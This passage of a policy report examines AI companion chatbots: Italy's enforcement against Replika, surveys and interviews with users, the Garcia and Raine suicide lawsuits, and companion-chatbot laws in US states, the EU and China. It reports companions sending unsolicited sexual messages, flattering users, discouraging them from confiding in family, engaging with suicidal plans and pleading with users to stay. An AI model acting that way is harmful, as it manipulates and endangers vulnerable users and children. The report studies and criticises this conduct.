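The Garante tested whether Replika kept children out, which neither the audit nor the policy brief covers for the apps they discuss. On 2 February 2023 it issued an emergency order that stopped Luka from processing the data of people in Italy, citing risks to children and other vulnerable users. Luka blocked access from the country. In June the Garante agreed to suspend the order if Luka met conditions that included asking for users' ages and showing them an updated privacy policy before they registered.

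Formal charges followed in February 2024. Luka had answered the authority's earlier questions, but it didn't respond to the charges or ask for a hearing. In its decision of April 2025, Garante Privacy found three main failures as of the date of the emergency order:

- Legal basis: Luka had not stated which legal basis applied to which use of data. Its policy referred only to providing the service, to consent and to whatever else the law authorised, and did not give a basis for training the model.
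- Transparency: the policy was available only in English and didn't explain how long Luka kept data. It told children under 13 not to submit personal data but didn't make clear that the service was for adults only.
- Children: people could sign up with a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users even when they said they were minors.

Luka said the app had asked for users' ages before the order, but the authority found no age check. The lack of a check breached data protection law, partly because a service meant for adults has no need to collect children's data.

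Luka later added an age check, which the authority found easy to get around. A child could register with a false date of birth, then enter the real one in their profile and keep using the app. Anyone who failed the check was supposed to wait 24 hours before trying again, but they could register at once in a private browsing window with a different email address, even an invented one. If users clearly said they were under 18, the app asked them to confirm that they were over 18.

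The authority was satisfied with only some of Replika's changes, although the AI Accountability Lab brief describes it as satisfied with the changes. Those it accepted included a new policy that matched each use of data to a legal basis. The authority gave Luka thirty days to repair the age check and fix three remaining faults in the policy: it was only in English, didn't explain how long Luka kept data, and could mislead people about transfers to the United States. Luka stored users' data on American servers but told the authority that it collected the data directly from users and did not transfer it out of the EU.

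Luka also claimed to have an establishment in the Netherlands, which would have put the Dutch authority in charge of the case. It didn't name the Dutch company or provide any documents, and the Garante rejected the claim. The GDPR applied because Luka had offered Replika to people in Italy. Companies therefore can't escape the GDPR by choosing the law of California or Singapore in their terms, although a regulator may find it hard to collect a fine from a firm with no staff or property in Europe.

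The fine was €5 million, according to Garante Privacy's *AI*, a press release from May 2025. The authority also opened a second investigation, into how Luka trains its model. It asked what data the company uses, how it assesses the risks and whether it anonymizes the data. The 2025 decision therefore doesn't settle whether a company may lawfully train a model on what users tell it in confidence, which is the issue that matters most for Dana's remark.

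According to a note on the press release, an appeal is pending. The Garante has since lost another case about AI. In March, the Tribunale di Roma (2026) heard OpenAI's challenge to a €15 million fine. The court annulled the fine, almost entirely because of one procedural point, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close*. That ruling doesn't decide Luka's appeal, but it shows that a court can annul a fine for reasons that have little to do with how a company treated people's data.

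In July 2026 the authority also fined the maker of Character.AI €158,000. Minors could use the app. The reasons for the fine were an inadequate privacy notice, weak protection and age checks for minors, and delays in assessing risks and appointing an EU representative, according to *AI*, a news agency report by Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor. The fine was less than one cent per user, based on Muldoon and Mullally's figure of more than 20 million monthly users worldwide.

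The AI Accountability Lab researchers argue that these fines have not deterred other companies, since the apps they audited had many of the same faults. The Italian case may still have changed Luka's behaviour. Luka told the authority in 2023 that it had not appointed an EU representative, and Replika is now the only one of the five apps for which the researchers could find one. Luka's competitors may not have changed because they could reasonably expect that no regulator would investigate them.

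## What users and families report in surveys, interviews and lawsuits

Researchers have surveyed users and interviewed them at length to learn what chatbot apps mean to them, since audits can only record what the apps do. Bereaved parents have also told their stories in court. This evidence includes the gravest reports of harm from chatbots, but all of it, including the survey figures, is easy to misread.

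### How many people turn to chatbots for comfort

The best figures for the United States come from the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organisation. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 adults in February 2026 and found that 49% used chatbots. Of those users, 20% said they ever used chatbots for "emotional support or advice" and 8% for "companionship". As shares of all adults, the figures are 10% and 4%, so accurate reports can differ by a factor of two depending on which group they describe. Younger adults are more likely to seek support this way, and one in five of those under 30 say they do, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026).

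*How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. Of these teenagers, 12% had used a chatbot for emotional support or advice and 16% for casual conversation. The survey didn't ask about companionship. Pew's polling partner reached the teenagers through their parents, so some who had confided in a chatbot may not have said so, in case a parent saw the answer.

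Other surveys report much higher figures. Robb and Mann (2025), in *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a report for the advocacy group Common Sense Media, found that 72% of American teenagers had used "AI companions". Muldoon and Mullally's survey of young British adults found that 79% had. Rainie and Husser (2026), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, classified 27% of American adults who use the internet as "companion users". Common Sense Media's *AI Use by Tweens and Teens* (2026) reports that 37% of children who use AI, or about 32% of all children surveyed, have discussed their feelings or personal problems with it.

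| Survey | Sample | Use | Share of everyone surveyed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults | Companionship | 4% |
| Gottfried and colleagues | 5,119 US adults | Emotional support or advice | 10% |
| Rainie and Husser | 4,031 US adults online | Emotional or social use, including entertainment | 27% |
| McClain and colleagues | 1,458 US teenagers, 13–17 | Emotional support or advice | 12% |
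| Common Sense Media | 1,204 US children, 9–17 | Discussing feelings or personal problems | 32% |
| Robb and Mann | 1,060 US teenagers, 13–17 | Any use of "AI companions" | 72% |
| Muldoon and Mullally | 1,160 UK adults, 18–24 | Emotional advice or therapeutic support from an "AI companion" | 40% |
| Muldoon and Mullally | 1,160 UK adults, 18–24 | Any use of an "AI companion" | 79% |

Much of the difference between the two surveys comes from the wording. Robb and Mann told teenagers that AI companions were "like digital friends or characters" and that using ChatGPT or Claude as a companion could count. Robb later wondered whether some had confused companions with ordinary chatbots, according to Education Week (2025). When the same teenagers described how they used or saw AI companions, 46% called them a tool or program and only 9% a friend or best friend. Twelve percent used them for emotional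 or mental health support, the same share Pew found, even though one survey's headline figure is six times as high as the other's.

News coverage quickly lost the distinction between trying an AI companion and using AI for companionship. Axios' *Teens flock to companion bots despite risks* (2025) reported that 72% of teenagers "use AI for companionship", but that figure would include a teenager who once tried a pirate character on Character.AI out of curiosity. Common Sense Media's press release for the survey, *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* (2025), quoted the group's chief executive describing a generation that is replacing human connection. But in the survey, 80% of the teenagers who used companions spent more time with their friends than with the AI, and 6% spent less.

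The 27% in Rainie and Husser's poll also shrinks when broken down by use. Two-thirds of their companion users had used AI for entertainment, while 32% had discussed feelings with it and 20% had used it because of loneliness. Multiplying the last two shares by 27% gives about 9% and 5% of adults online, close to Pew's figures for support and companionship. Only 17% of the companion users said AI had become somewhat like a friend or confidante, and 45% called it just a tool.

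The children's survey is harder to reconcile with Pew's. It asked about any kind of AI, and "discussing" a problem covers more than getting emotional support. It also asked how often children did this and offered "less than once a month" as an answer, so they may have counted rare occasions that they would have left out of a yes-or-no question. Dana might say yes to a question about "personal problems" and no to one about "companionship", because she doesn't think of herself as lonely.

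The British participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and may be keener on new technology than most people their age. Only 10% gave friendship as a reason for using AI companions.

Pew asked the clearest questions, and its results suggest that about one in ten American adults and one in eight teenagers have used a chatbot for emotional support. About one adult in 25, or roughly ten million people, uses one for companionship. These figures don't distinguish someone who asked for advice once from someone who talks to a chatbot every night.

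Surveys are less informative about dependence. In the British survey, 17% said yes when asked whether they sometimes felt dependent on an AI companion "and use it more than you would like". That question combines two things, so someone who feels dependent but is content with how much they use the companion cannot answer accurately. Common Sense Media asked children how hard it would be to stop using AI for a month. Among those who used AI, 20% said it would be very or somewhat hard, compared with 42% of daily users, but many may have been thinking of using AI for homework.

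### What people say they get from it

Users mostly describe the benefits in modest terms. Among teenagers who had used AI companions, 30% told Robb and Mann they did so for entertainment. Other reasons included being able to talk at any time (17%), not being judged (14%), and being able to say things they wouldn't tell friends or family (12%). About 39% had practised social skills with a companion and then used them in real life, most often to start conversations.

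In the British survey, 17% chose the lack of bias and judgment as the main benefit, while 3% chose feeling less alone. Muldoon and Mullally suggest that the machine appeals to some people because nobody is there to judge them, not as a substitute for a person. Someone ashamed of a problem may prefer to describe it to something with no inner life. That lack is a common objection to artificial companions, and it is why Sparrow thought a robot's company worthless.

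Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, studied Reddit discussions to learn why people turn to LLMs with life's problems. People valued anonymity and being able to confide without burdening anyone. They used chatbots to work through their feelings, rehearse difficult conversations and think about moral or religious questions. Huang and colleagues sort these uses by three psychological needs: relatedness (company and intimacy), competence (coping with problems) and autonomy (working out what one believes). Autonomy is easy to overlook in a debate about loneliness, but someone who asks a chatbot whether God is punishing them wants help with a question and may not be lonely.

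People worried about the same features they valued. Huang and colleagues describe tensions between support and dependency, and between validation and delusion. Other Reddit users argued about these tensions, some defending a poster's use of AI and others challenging it. The researchers paraphrased the posts to protect people's identities, and they do not claim that the posters are typical.

Some people describe a chatbot as a friend. The Washington Post's article about Rainie and Husser's poll took its headline, "A friend I can trust", from how Americans described their relationship with AI, according to Elon University's *Elon research on Americans’ use of AI companions*. But most users report little effect on their lives. In Pew's survey of adults, 74% of chatbot users said chatbots neither helped nor hurt their happiness, 16% said they helped and 9% said they hurt. For relationships with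 other people, 13% said they helped and 15% said they hurt. These figures include people who only ask chatbots for recipes, so they may hide larger effects among people who use chatbots for company.

### The harms that committed users describe

People who have talked to an AI companion for years can describe problems that pollsters wouldn't think to ask about. For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality*, Eom, Renner and Chinn (2026) interviewed 20 adults who used AI companions in November 2025. They recruited the participants from Reddit forums about AI companionship and didn't pay them. The participants had used companions for four months to five years, on apps such as Replika, Nomi and Kindroid or general assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude.

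Participants' most widespread complaint of actual harm was unsolicited sexual, violent or otherwise distressing messages. One participant had been using a Nomi character as "a mirror to help me process some of my emotions" when it began to express a sexual fetish. The participant contacted support, tried remedies from Reddit and deleted the character after a few weeks. Another had lasting nightmares after companions brought up sexual violence without warning.

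Some participants said that safety features had also hurt them. When one discussed feelings with ChatGPT, it switched to a safety mode with a different tone and a blue badge under the reply. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," said this participant, who filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI. Another said that filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about women's sexual health. People who have come to trust a particular voice can experience a change of tone as a rebuke, even though a designer may consider it a mild precaution.

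Participants also recognised risks in their own attachment. One described being emotionally dependent on ChatGPT and added, "I am not blind." Another, a self-described AI advocate, wanted researchers to treat addiction as a main harm. Two complained that companions were "yes men" who had to be told to criticise. Another participant pointed out that a companion has only the user's account of events, so it can reinforce a distorted view that a friend would question.

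Other people caused some of the worst experiences users reported. One woman posted a screenshot of a conversation with her AI companion and received death threats and rape threats. Some users hid their use because people assumed something was wrong with them. Eom and colleagues argue that this stigma makes users more dependent on the app and its forums, since they can't ask anyone else whether the relationship is good for them.

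Several participants had given up on privacy. One said that the "genie is out of the bottle", and another knew that data collection was a problem on a large scale but liked the convenience. Better privacy notices would probably not change what such people confide, because they already assume they have little privacy. Two participants had instead moved to models that run on their own computers.

Eom and colleagues treated participants as authorities on their own experience and didn't check their accounts against records. This is a reasonable way to learn how an unwanted message felt, but not to establish why it appeared. One participant said Nomi's lead developer told people who complained that they must have said something to prompt the behaviour. The conversation logs might show whether they had. Replika users have posted screenshots of similar unwanted advances, which makes the complaint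 plausible.

### The rules these users would accept

The participants rejected both a ban and a complete lack of restrictions. Several supported age limits because children may not recognise when a conversation has become inappropriate. But one objected to age checks by an outside company that would attach a name and birth date to the account, and another, who works with teenagers, expected teenagers to get around any check. One participant accepted intervention over suicide or paedophilia, but not guardrails that "basically neuter the personality of the AI".

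Participants also cared about how an intervention looks. One preferred the fixed notices on Google's Gemini, which add a medical or legal caution without changing how the chatbot talks. Another doubted that companies were serious about their restrictions, because pressing "retry" four or five times often produced the answer the chatbot had refused to give.

Eom and colleagues' own proposals include warning users before a major change to a model, letting them appeal against safety interventions, and letting them take their data to another service. They doubt that teaching users about the risks would achieve much by itself, since these users could explain the risks very well and stayed anyway.

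People who had left after a bad experience were not in the sample, and they might want stricter rules. Parents might want them too. In Pew's survey of teenagers' parents, 58% said they would not be okay with their teen getting emotional support from a chatbot, and 18% said they would be.

### When the company ends the relationship

Users can lose a companion when a company decides to close its app. Soulmate shut down at the end of September 2023, and the communication researcher Jaime Banks surveyed 58 of its users around that time. In *Deletion, departure, death* (2024), she describes reactions ranging from indifference to deep grief. Some users compared the loss to the death of someone they loved, and some tried to recreate their companion on another app. Some knew the companion was software but insisted that their feelings about it were real.

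Because Banks collected these accounts as the loss was happening, people didn't have to reconstruct their feelings from memory. But the users who cared most were probably the most likely to respond, so the survey can't be used to estimate what share of Soulmate's customers grieved. Their grief, like the distress over Replika's changes in 2023, is evidence against the idea that users are only pretending. It doesn't prove that the relationships were bad for them, since people also grieve for relationships that did them good.

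A company can also take away a companion without closing the app. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older model GPT-4o, whose manner many users loved. One participant told Eom and colleagues that the change was like having a companion "ripped out of my arms". OpenAI restored the model to paying customers within days and retired it later. Another participant spent a stressful week trying to recover a companion after an update on Kindroid.

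Eom and colleagues point out that a company that sells relationships has a reason to preserve them, whereas relationships are incidental to a general assistant. That incentive didn't protect Soulmate's users, because it lasts only as long as the company wants to run the app. Knox and colleagues worry about the opposite problem, companions that never leave. The two concerns are compatible, since an ending that users can expect and prepare for is very different from a notice that the servers are about to shut down.

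### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with characters on Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its founders and Google in a federal court in Florida. Google had licensed the company's technology and rehired the founders.

In her complaint, the mother alleges that the company released a dangerous product to children without adequate warnings and designed its characters to seem like real people. She says that her son became attached to one of them and withdrew from his normal life, that characters had sexual conversations with him, and that the app did not respond adequately when he spoke of suicide. No court has found these allegations to be true.

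Character Technologies asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing mainly that the characters' words were speech protected by the First Amendment. Google argued that it had not made or run the app. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway dismissed the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed most of the others to proceed, including product liability claims based on the app's design rather than on the ideas its characters expressed. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech.

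The ruling meant that a family could sue over a chatbot's design much as they might sue over a faulty car. But a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case has to assume that the facts alleged in the complaint are true, so Conway decided only that the allegations, if proved, could make the companies liable. She made no finding about what caused the boy's death.

In January 2026 the parties told the court they had agreed to settle, as did families with similar cases in other states. They did not disclose the terms. A settlement is not an admission of fault, and this one meant no jury would weigh the evidence. By then Character.AI had stopped people under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, and several states had drafted or passed laws on companion chatbots.

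### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria, sued OpenAI in a San Francisco court that August. According to their complaint, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork and came to treat it as his closest confidant. They allege that it encouraged him to keep his feelings from his family and engaged with his suicidal plans when it should have ended the conversation. They also allege that OpenAI rushed the release of GPT-4o and designed it to foster dependence.

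OpenAI denied responsibility in its November 2025 answer to the complaint. It said that Adam had had suicidal thoughts long before he used ChatGPT, that the complaint quoted his conversations selectively, and that the full record showed ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. It also argued that he had broken its terms, which required parental consent for minors and prohibited users from bypassing its safeguards.

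Both sides could be right about what the logs contain, since a chatbot can recommend a helpline many times and still respond dangerously at other times. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI publicly acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. That supports one part of the family's account of how ChatGPT could fail, but it isn't an admission that this happened to Adam or caused his death.

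The case was still pending in December 2025, and no court had ruled on whether ChatGPT contributed to his death. Seven more lawsuits were filed in California in November 2025, four of them about people who died by suicide. In the other three, the users themselves said that ChatGPT had caused them serious psychological harm.

### Whether a chatbot caused a death

Lawsuits like these can provide better evidence than most testimony because they often include long, dated records of what the user and the chatbot wrote. These records can show that a safeguard failed and how badly, that a chatbot discouraged someone from confiding in a relative, or that a conversation became darker over several months. But each side chooses the passages it quotes, and the records leave out most of what else was happening in the user's life.

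Parents who sue over a child's death have usually read the conversations only afterwards, when every exchange looks like a step towards the death. They may still be right, and a teenager may well have told a chatbot things that nobody else knew. But another person in the same distress might have had similar conversations and recovered, and their family would have had no reason to take the transcript to court.

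People can also present allegations as facts when they repeat them. Robb and Mann call the dangers of AI companions "real, serious, and well documented", but one of their examples, a 17-year-old who became isolated and had violent meltdowns, comes from press coverage of his family's lawsuit. Muldoon and Mullally write that Setzer's case highlights how heavy chatbot use can worsen suicidal thoughts, but his mother would have had to prove that it did so in his case.

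We also can't tell from a list of deaths how often chatbots contribute to suicide. Worldwide, about 9 people in 100,000 die by suicide each year. If ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users died at that rate, more than 100,000 of them would die by suicide each year even if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have talked to it about their despair. If ChatGPT raised the risk by 1%, it would cause about a thousand extra deaths a year, too few to detect in the total. The few cases that reach court are consistent with either no effect or an increase of this size.

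A court can decide that a company is liable for a particular death without knowing how often such deaths occur, because it has to judge only what probably happened to one person. To estimate that rate, researchers would need to compare people who were at similar risk beforehand but used chatbots differently. They would need the same comparison to test a user's claim that a chatbot kept them alive.

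## Which concerns laws address and how

Lawmakers are writing rules for chatbots before researchers have established how often chatbots harm people. American legislators introduced nearly 126 chatbot bills in 37 states in 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026), and the European Union and China have also drafted rules. These texts show which concerns lawmakers thought serious enough to act on, but the omission of a concern is weaker evidence that lawmakers thought it unimportant. A legislature may leave out a concern because another law already covers it, companies lobbied against it, or the courts might strike the rule down.

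### What twelve state laws require

*What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion-chatbot laws that twelve states had passed by 1 September 2026. The laws of New York, California and Hawaii were already in force, and the other nine take effect in 2027.

| Duty | States | Main differences |
|---|---|---|
| Tell users that they are talking to an AI | All twelve | Washington also requires providers to stop chatbots from claiming to be human to anyone; several states require this only for minors |
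| Detect suicidal thoughts or self-harm and refer the user to help | All twelve | Colorado, Georgia and Oregon require further steps when the signs are severe or repeated; some laws add eating disorders or violence |
| Give minors extra protection, such as blocking sexual content | All but New York and Rhode Island | Colorado and Georgia require providers to estimate users' ages, Georgia only where the risk justifies it |
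| Limit manipulative design | Generally for minors only | Typical targets are rewards for longer use and messages that discourage a child from asking adults for help |
| Don't pose as a mental-health professional | Several | Colorado adds other professions, including dietitians and attorneys |

Adults get much less protection from manipulation than minors do. Most of these laws require companies to tell adult users that their companion is an AI and to have a protocol for responding if they mention suicide, but still allow the companion to act hurt when an adult says good night.

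Connecticut's law is unusually strict. It forbids offering a companion chatbot to minors if the provider could reasonably foresee that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions. Most other states require reasonable measures to prevent such interactions. An LLM can produce almost any text if a user tries hard enough, so a provider may find it easier to take reasonable measures than to show that its chatbot isn't capable of these interactions.

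The main duties these laws share don't include protecting privacy, the concern that articles on AI therapists mention most, although parental controls can include privacy settings. General data protection law covers some privacy concerns. The shared duties match the concerns raised by the publicised deaths of teenagers much more closely than those in the ethics literature.

The laws also differ in how they define a companion chatbot. Most of the twelve cover systems with human-like features that sustain a relationship over repeated conversations. New York's 2025 law, for instance, describes a system that remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska use broader language that covers any chatbot that "simulates human conversation and interaction". All the states except Hawaii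 exempt chatbots with business uses or other narrow functions.

### Why other counts differ

*AI Chatbots* (JCOTS, 2026), a report for Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science, counts 16 chatbot laws, a number taken from the Future of Privacy Forum's tracker. The August edition of *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the same twelve laws as Tobey and colleagues, plus one each from Maine, New Hampshire and Utah and a second from New York. It includes laws on mental-health chatbots and on chatbots in general, whereas Tobey and colleagues covered only companion chatbots.

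The Virginian report also refers to 16 states, but New York appears twice in its list of 16 laws, so there are only 15. Its summary gives 16 as the total for 2026, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Enacted AI Legislation* (2026) dates five of those laws to 2025. Moen's October count of twelve companion-chatbot laws in eleven states must cover a different set from the twelve laws that Tobey and colleagues compared, which come from twelve states.

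California and New York have each added a law since August, which brings the tracker's total to at least 18. California's governor signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September. It requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, 2026, *Adam's Law*). For Maine's law, the tracker records only a duty to disclose that the chatbot isn't human. Both count equally in the total.

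### New York's twelve forbidden features

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), which Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law applies to any generative AI system that people can talk to and that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", including ChatGPT and Replika. It exempts businesses' internal tools, as well as customer-service, research and technical systems that can't respond on other topics.

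The law prohibits twelve "unsafe" features in conversations with minors. The statute lists the features without giving the concerns behind them, so the concerns in the last column are an interpretation.

| | What the chatbot may not do | Main concern |
|---|---|---|
| a | Suggest that it is a real or fictional character who is human, alive or has human emotions | Deception |
| b | State or imply that it has a personal or professional relationship with the user, or a role of authority | Deception, dependence |
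| c | Present outputs as its personal opinions or as emotional appeals | Manipulation |
| d | Flatter the user or engage in sycophancy | Sycophancy |
| e | Bring up the user's emotions beyond directly answering a prompt | Dependence, privacy |
| f | Use health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Dependence, privacy |
| g | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Deception |
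| h | Use any other feature that simulates companionship or deceives minors, once the attorney general has identified it in regulations | Dependence, deception |
| i | Promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or unlawful or abusive use of drugs or alcohol | Dangerous content |
| j | Encourage secrecy, isolation or avoiding help from professionals or suitable adults | Isolation |
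| k | Optimise engagement in ways that override its safety guardrails | Manipulation |
| l | Produce or facilitate sexually explicit material | Sexual harm |

Suppose Dana's nephew Leo, who is 15, opens an account on her app and creates a character called Max. If Max writes, "I missed you. What upset you today?", the first sentence suggests a human emotion (a) and probably a personal relationship (b). The second asks about Leo's feelings unprompted (e). Reviewers struggled to categorise this message, but it would plainly be illegal under New York's law.

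The law also applies in odder cases. Feature (a) includes fictional characters, so a chatbot that plays Juliet for an English class may break the law even if every pupil knows it is make-believe. Feature (c) covers opinions that the user asked for, so if Leo asked Max which of two novels he preferred, Max couldn't say. A homework assistant couldn't use what Leo told it on Monday about his dyslexia to help him on Tuesday.

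The memory rule also has no exception for safety. If Leo mentions suicidal thoughts at night, Max apparently could not use that information the next day, when it might matter most. A court might read the rule less literally, or the attorney general's regulations might fix the problem.

The rules also have gaps. Telling a user "I exist solely for you" would be an unlawful emotional appeal, but it is not obvious that the most effective tactic in the goodbye experiments, hinting at one more thing to say, would count as one. Feature (k) prohibits optimising engagement only where doing so overrides safety guardrails.

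A company may offer these features to a user only after it has used an approved method to determine that the user isn't a minor. People whose ages it hasn't checked therefore get the restricted version, according to the governor's office, as reported in *New York bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids* (Stanciuc, 2026). Until the attorney general's rules take effect, a company can accept a user's word that they are under 18 but not that they are an adult. It must offer more than one way to check age, including one that doesn't rely on government ID or that keeps the user anonymous, and must delete the data immediately afterwards unless another law requires it to keep them.

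The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation and the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and algorithms trained on them. Companies can't use their terms of service to escape liability, which matters because the apps Rauh and colleagues audited tried to make users responsible for their own safety. The law doesn't expressly let families sue. California's SB 243 does let injured people sue, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*.

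### Manipulation and dependence in EU law

The EU has no law specifically about AI companions, as Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted in May, but its AI Act restricts manipulation by AI systems of any kind. Article 5 has applied since February 2025. To show a breach of its main ban on manipulation, an authority would have to establish that:

1. the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques;
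2. these appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision;
3. people therefore make a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made; and
4. the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies whether this distortion is the technique's objective or only its effect. This would help an authority if nobody at the company had planned Sam's sulking, although lawyers could still argue about whether it was "purposefully" manipulative. According to the Act's preamble, harm can also accumulate over time. But significant harm is a high threshold, and a slightly delayed goodbye wouldn't reach it. The Act separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation, again only where significant harm is likely. Loneliness isn't listed, so a court would have to decide whether it counts as a social situation.

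Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design systems so that people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious from the context. The maker of an app that advertises AI girlfriends might argue that this exception means its customers need no notice at all. Article 50 also doesn't require repeated reminders. The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026. Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) reported in the spring that EU negotiators had agreed to amend other parts of the Act before most of its provisions took effect on that date.

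On 17 September 2026 the European Commission published its *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, which is aimed more directly at dependence. The proposal is best known for restricting social media accounts for children under 15, but its Article 14 covers chatbots. Roeingh (2026) describes the main duties in *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?* Providers of AI companions and general chatbots that minors can access would have to avoid features that simulate relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". By default, they couldn't reuse information from a minor's earlier conversations, except where safety requires it. They would also have to assess risks before launch and, unless they are small firms, monitor those risks afterwards.

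The European Parliament and national governments may still change this proposal. Parliament has already called for a stricter rule in one respect, a minimum age of 16 for AI companions, or 13 with parental consent, according to its *Children should be at least 16 to access social media, say MEPs*.

### China's draft rules on human-like AI

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft rules on "anthropomorphic" AI services in December 2025 and took comments until 25 January 2026. The draft covers AI services that simulate human personality and communication and interact with people emotionally. Providers may not design these services with the goal of replacing social contact, controlling users' psychology or inducing dependence. They must tell users that they are talking to an AI and, after two hours of continuous use, show a pop-up suggesting a break.

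The draft would also require providers of emotional companionship to let users leave easily and to stop when users ask, which would rule out most of the goodbye tactics. Providers would have to assess users' emotions and how dependent they are, and intervene when they find extreme emotion or signs of addiction. Minors would need a guardian's explicit consent for emotional companionship. The final rules may differ on any of these points.

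Unlike New York's new law, the draft would protect adults from design that fosters dependence. But a company would have to analyse intimate conversations to assess how dependent someone is, and in China it would do so under rules that also restrict political content. This is unlikely to reassure people who worry about what Sam's maker knows.

### One app under three regimes

The differences between the duties are clearest when we apply them to the same app. In this example, Leo's app knows his age, and he talks to Max for two hours on a Sunday evening.

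| What the app does | New York | European Union | China's 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max says he missed Leo | Prohibited | AI Act: allowed unless part of seriously harmful manipulation. KIDS Act proposal: prohibited if likely to create dependence | Allowed with a guardian's consent, if dependence isn't a design goal |
| Max recalls last week's quarrel with Leo's mother | Prohibited | AI Act: no specific rule. KIDS Act proposal: prohibited by default, except for safety | No general ban on memory |
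| Max pleads with Leo to stay | Prohibited as an emotional appeal | As for "I missed you" | Prohibited if it obstructs his exit |
| The conversation reaches two hours | No reminder yet; the 2025 law requires one every three hours | No fixed interval in the AI Act | Reminder to take a break |

If Dana uses the app instead, and it has confirmed that she is an adult, New York's twelve prohibitions wouldn't apply. The state's 2025 law would still require AI notices and a suicide protocol. The proposed KIDS Act wouldn't protect her either, but most of the duties in China's draft would still apply. A company that wanted one version for all three places would probably have to remove Max's memory and most of his personality for minors, add reminders and easy exits for everyone, and monitor users for dependence.

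### How could a provider test for emotional dependence?

The Commission's proposal and China's draft both use dependence as a legal test, but dependence is at least as hard to define in a statute as in a questionnaire. New York's legislators mostly avoided this problem by prohibiting certain features. Roeingh points out that a child may confide in an AI companion and find comfort without obvious harm, and that the same design may affect a 10-year-old and a 17-year-old differently. Consistently warm replies can make a chatbot feel like a friend even if it never calls itself one. This warmth can come from training, which Article 14 doesn't expressly address.

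A provider could begin with simulated users, checking whether the character pleads, claims to be irreplaceable or discourages other friendships. These tests would catch crude designs with little effort, but they can't show how six months of talking to a pleasant character affects a child. To learn that, the provider would need to follow real users. With families' consent, it could turn memory off for a random subset of young people already using the app, then ask all participants months later whether they had tried and failed to cut down, or had stopped seeing friends.

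Such a trial would have to be large. Suppose that memory raises the share of young users who become dependent from 1% to 1.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical significance, the provider would need about this many people in each group:

n ≈ 7.85 × (0.01 × 0.99 + 0.015 × 0.985) / (0.015 − 0.01)² ≈ 7,750

The percentages are invented, but a rise of that size would mean 5,000 more dependent users in every million. None of the companionship trials described earlier had that many participants. A company with millions of users could run a trial that large, but a start-up couldn't.

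Monitoring after launch is also difficult because most alarms from an LLM detector would probably be false, as the test by Nguyen and colleagues suggests. A provider could still use such a detector to compare two versions of its app, since the errors might be similar in both. Deciding from an alarm that a particular child was dependent would be much riskier.

Because the evidence is thin, the burden of proof matters a great deal. Under the AI Act's ban on manipulation, an authority must prove the technique, its effect and the likely harm, and would often fail. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wants companies to show that their products are safe before they reach children, according to the 5Rights Foundation's *EU says tech firms must prove safety before accessing children*. But no company can currently prove that a warm, attentive character won't make some teenagers dependent, so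 her standard would amount to a ban if regulators took it literally. If they instead accepted any plausible risk assessment, the requirement would mostly produce paperwork.

New York's attorney general would need to prove only that a company offered a forbidden feature without properly establishing that the user was an adult. This is far easier to enforce, but some children will lose features that would have done them no harm. A workable compromise for the EU might be to require companies to test specific features, publish the results and remove any that do worse than an available alternative.

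### Do reminders that "this is an AI" work?

All twelve state laws require disclosure, so it matters whether disclosure does any good. The intervals that Gluck and Fryc record vary:

| Reminder schedule | States |
|---|---|
| Every three hours for everyone | Colorado, Iowa, New York, Rhode Island |
| Every three hours for everyone, hourly for minors | Connecticut, Georgia, Washington |
| Disclosure for everyone, with a reminder every three hours for minors | California, Idaho, Nebraska, Oregon |
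| Disclosure for everyone, with an hourly reminder for minors | Hawaii |

The reminders for minors in California and Hawaii also cover taking a break, while Oregon's are break reminders only.

The experiments on AI labels described earlier don't settle this, because no participant had a long relationship with the source. A disclosure could help a person who has mistaken a chatbot for a human, or a child who is unsure what it is. A reminder would have to help Dana in some other way, perhaps by interrupting the conversation.

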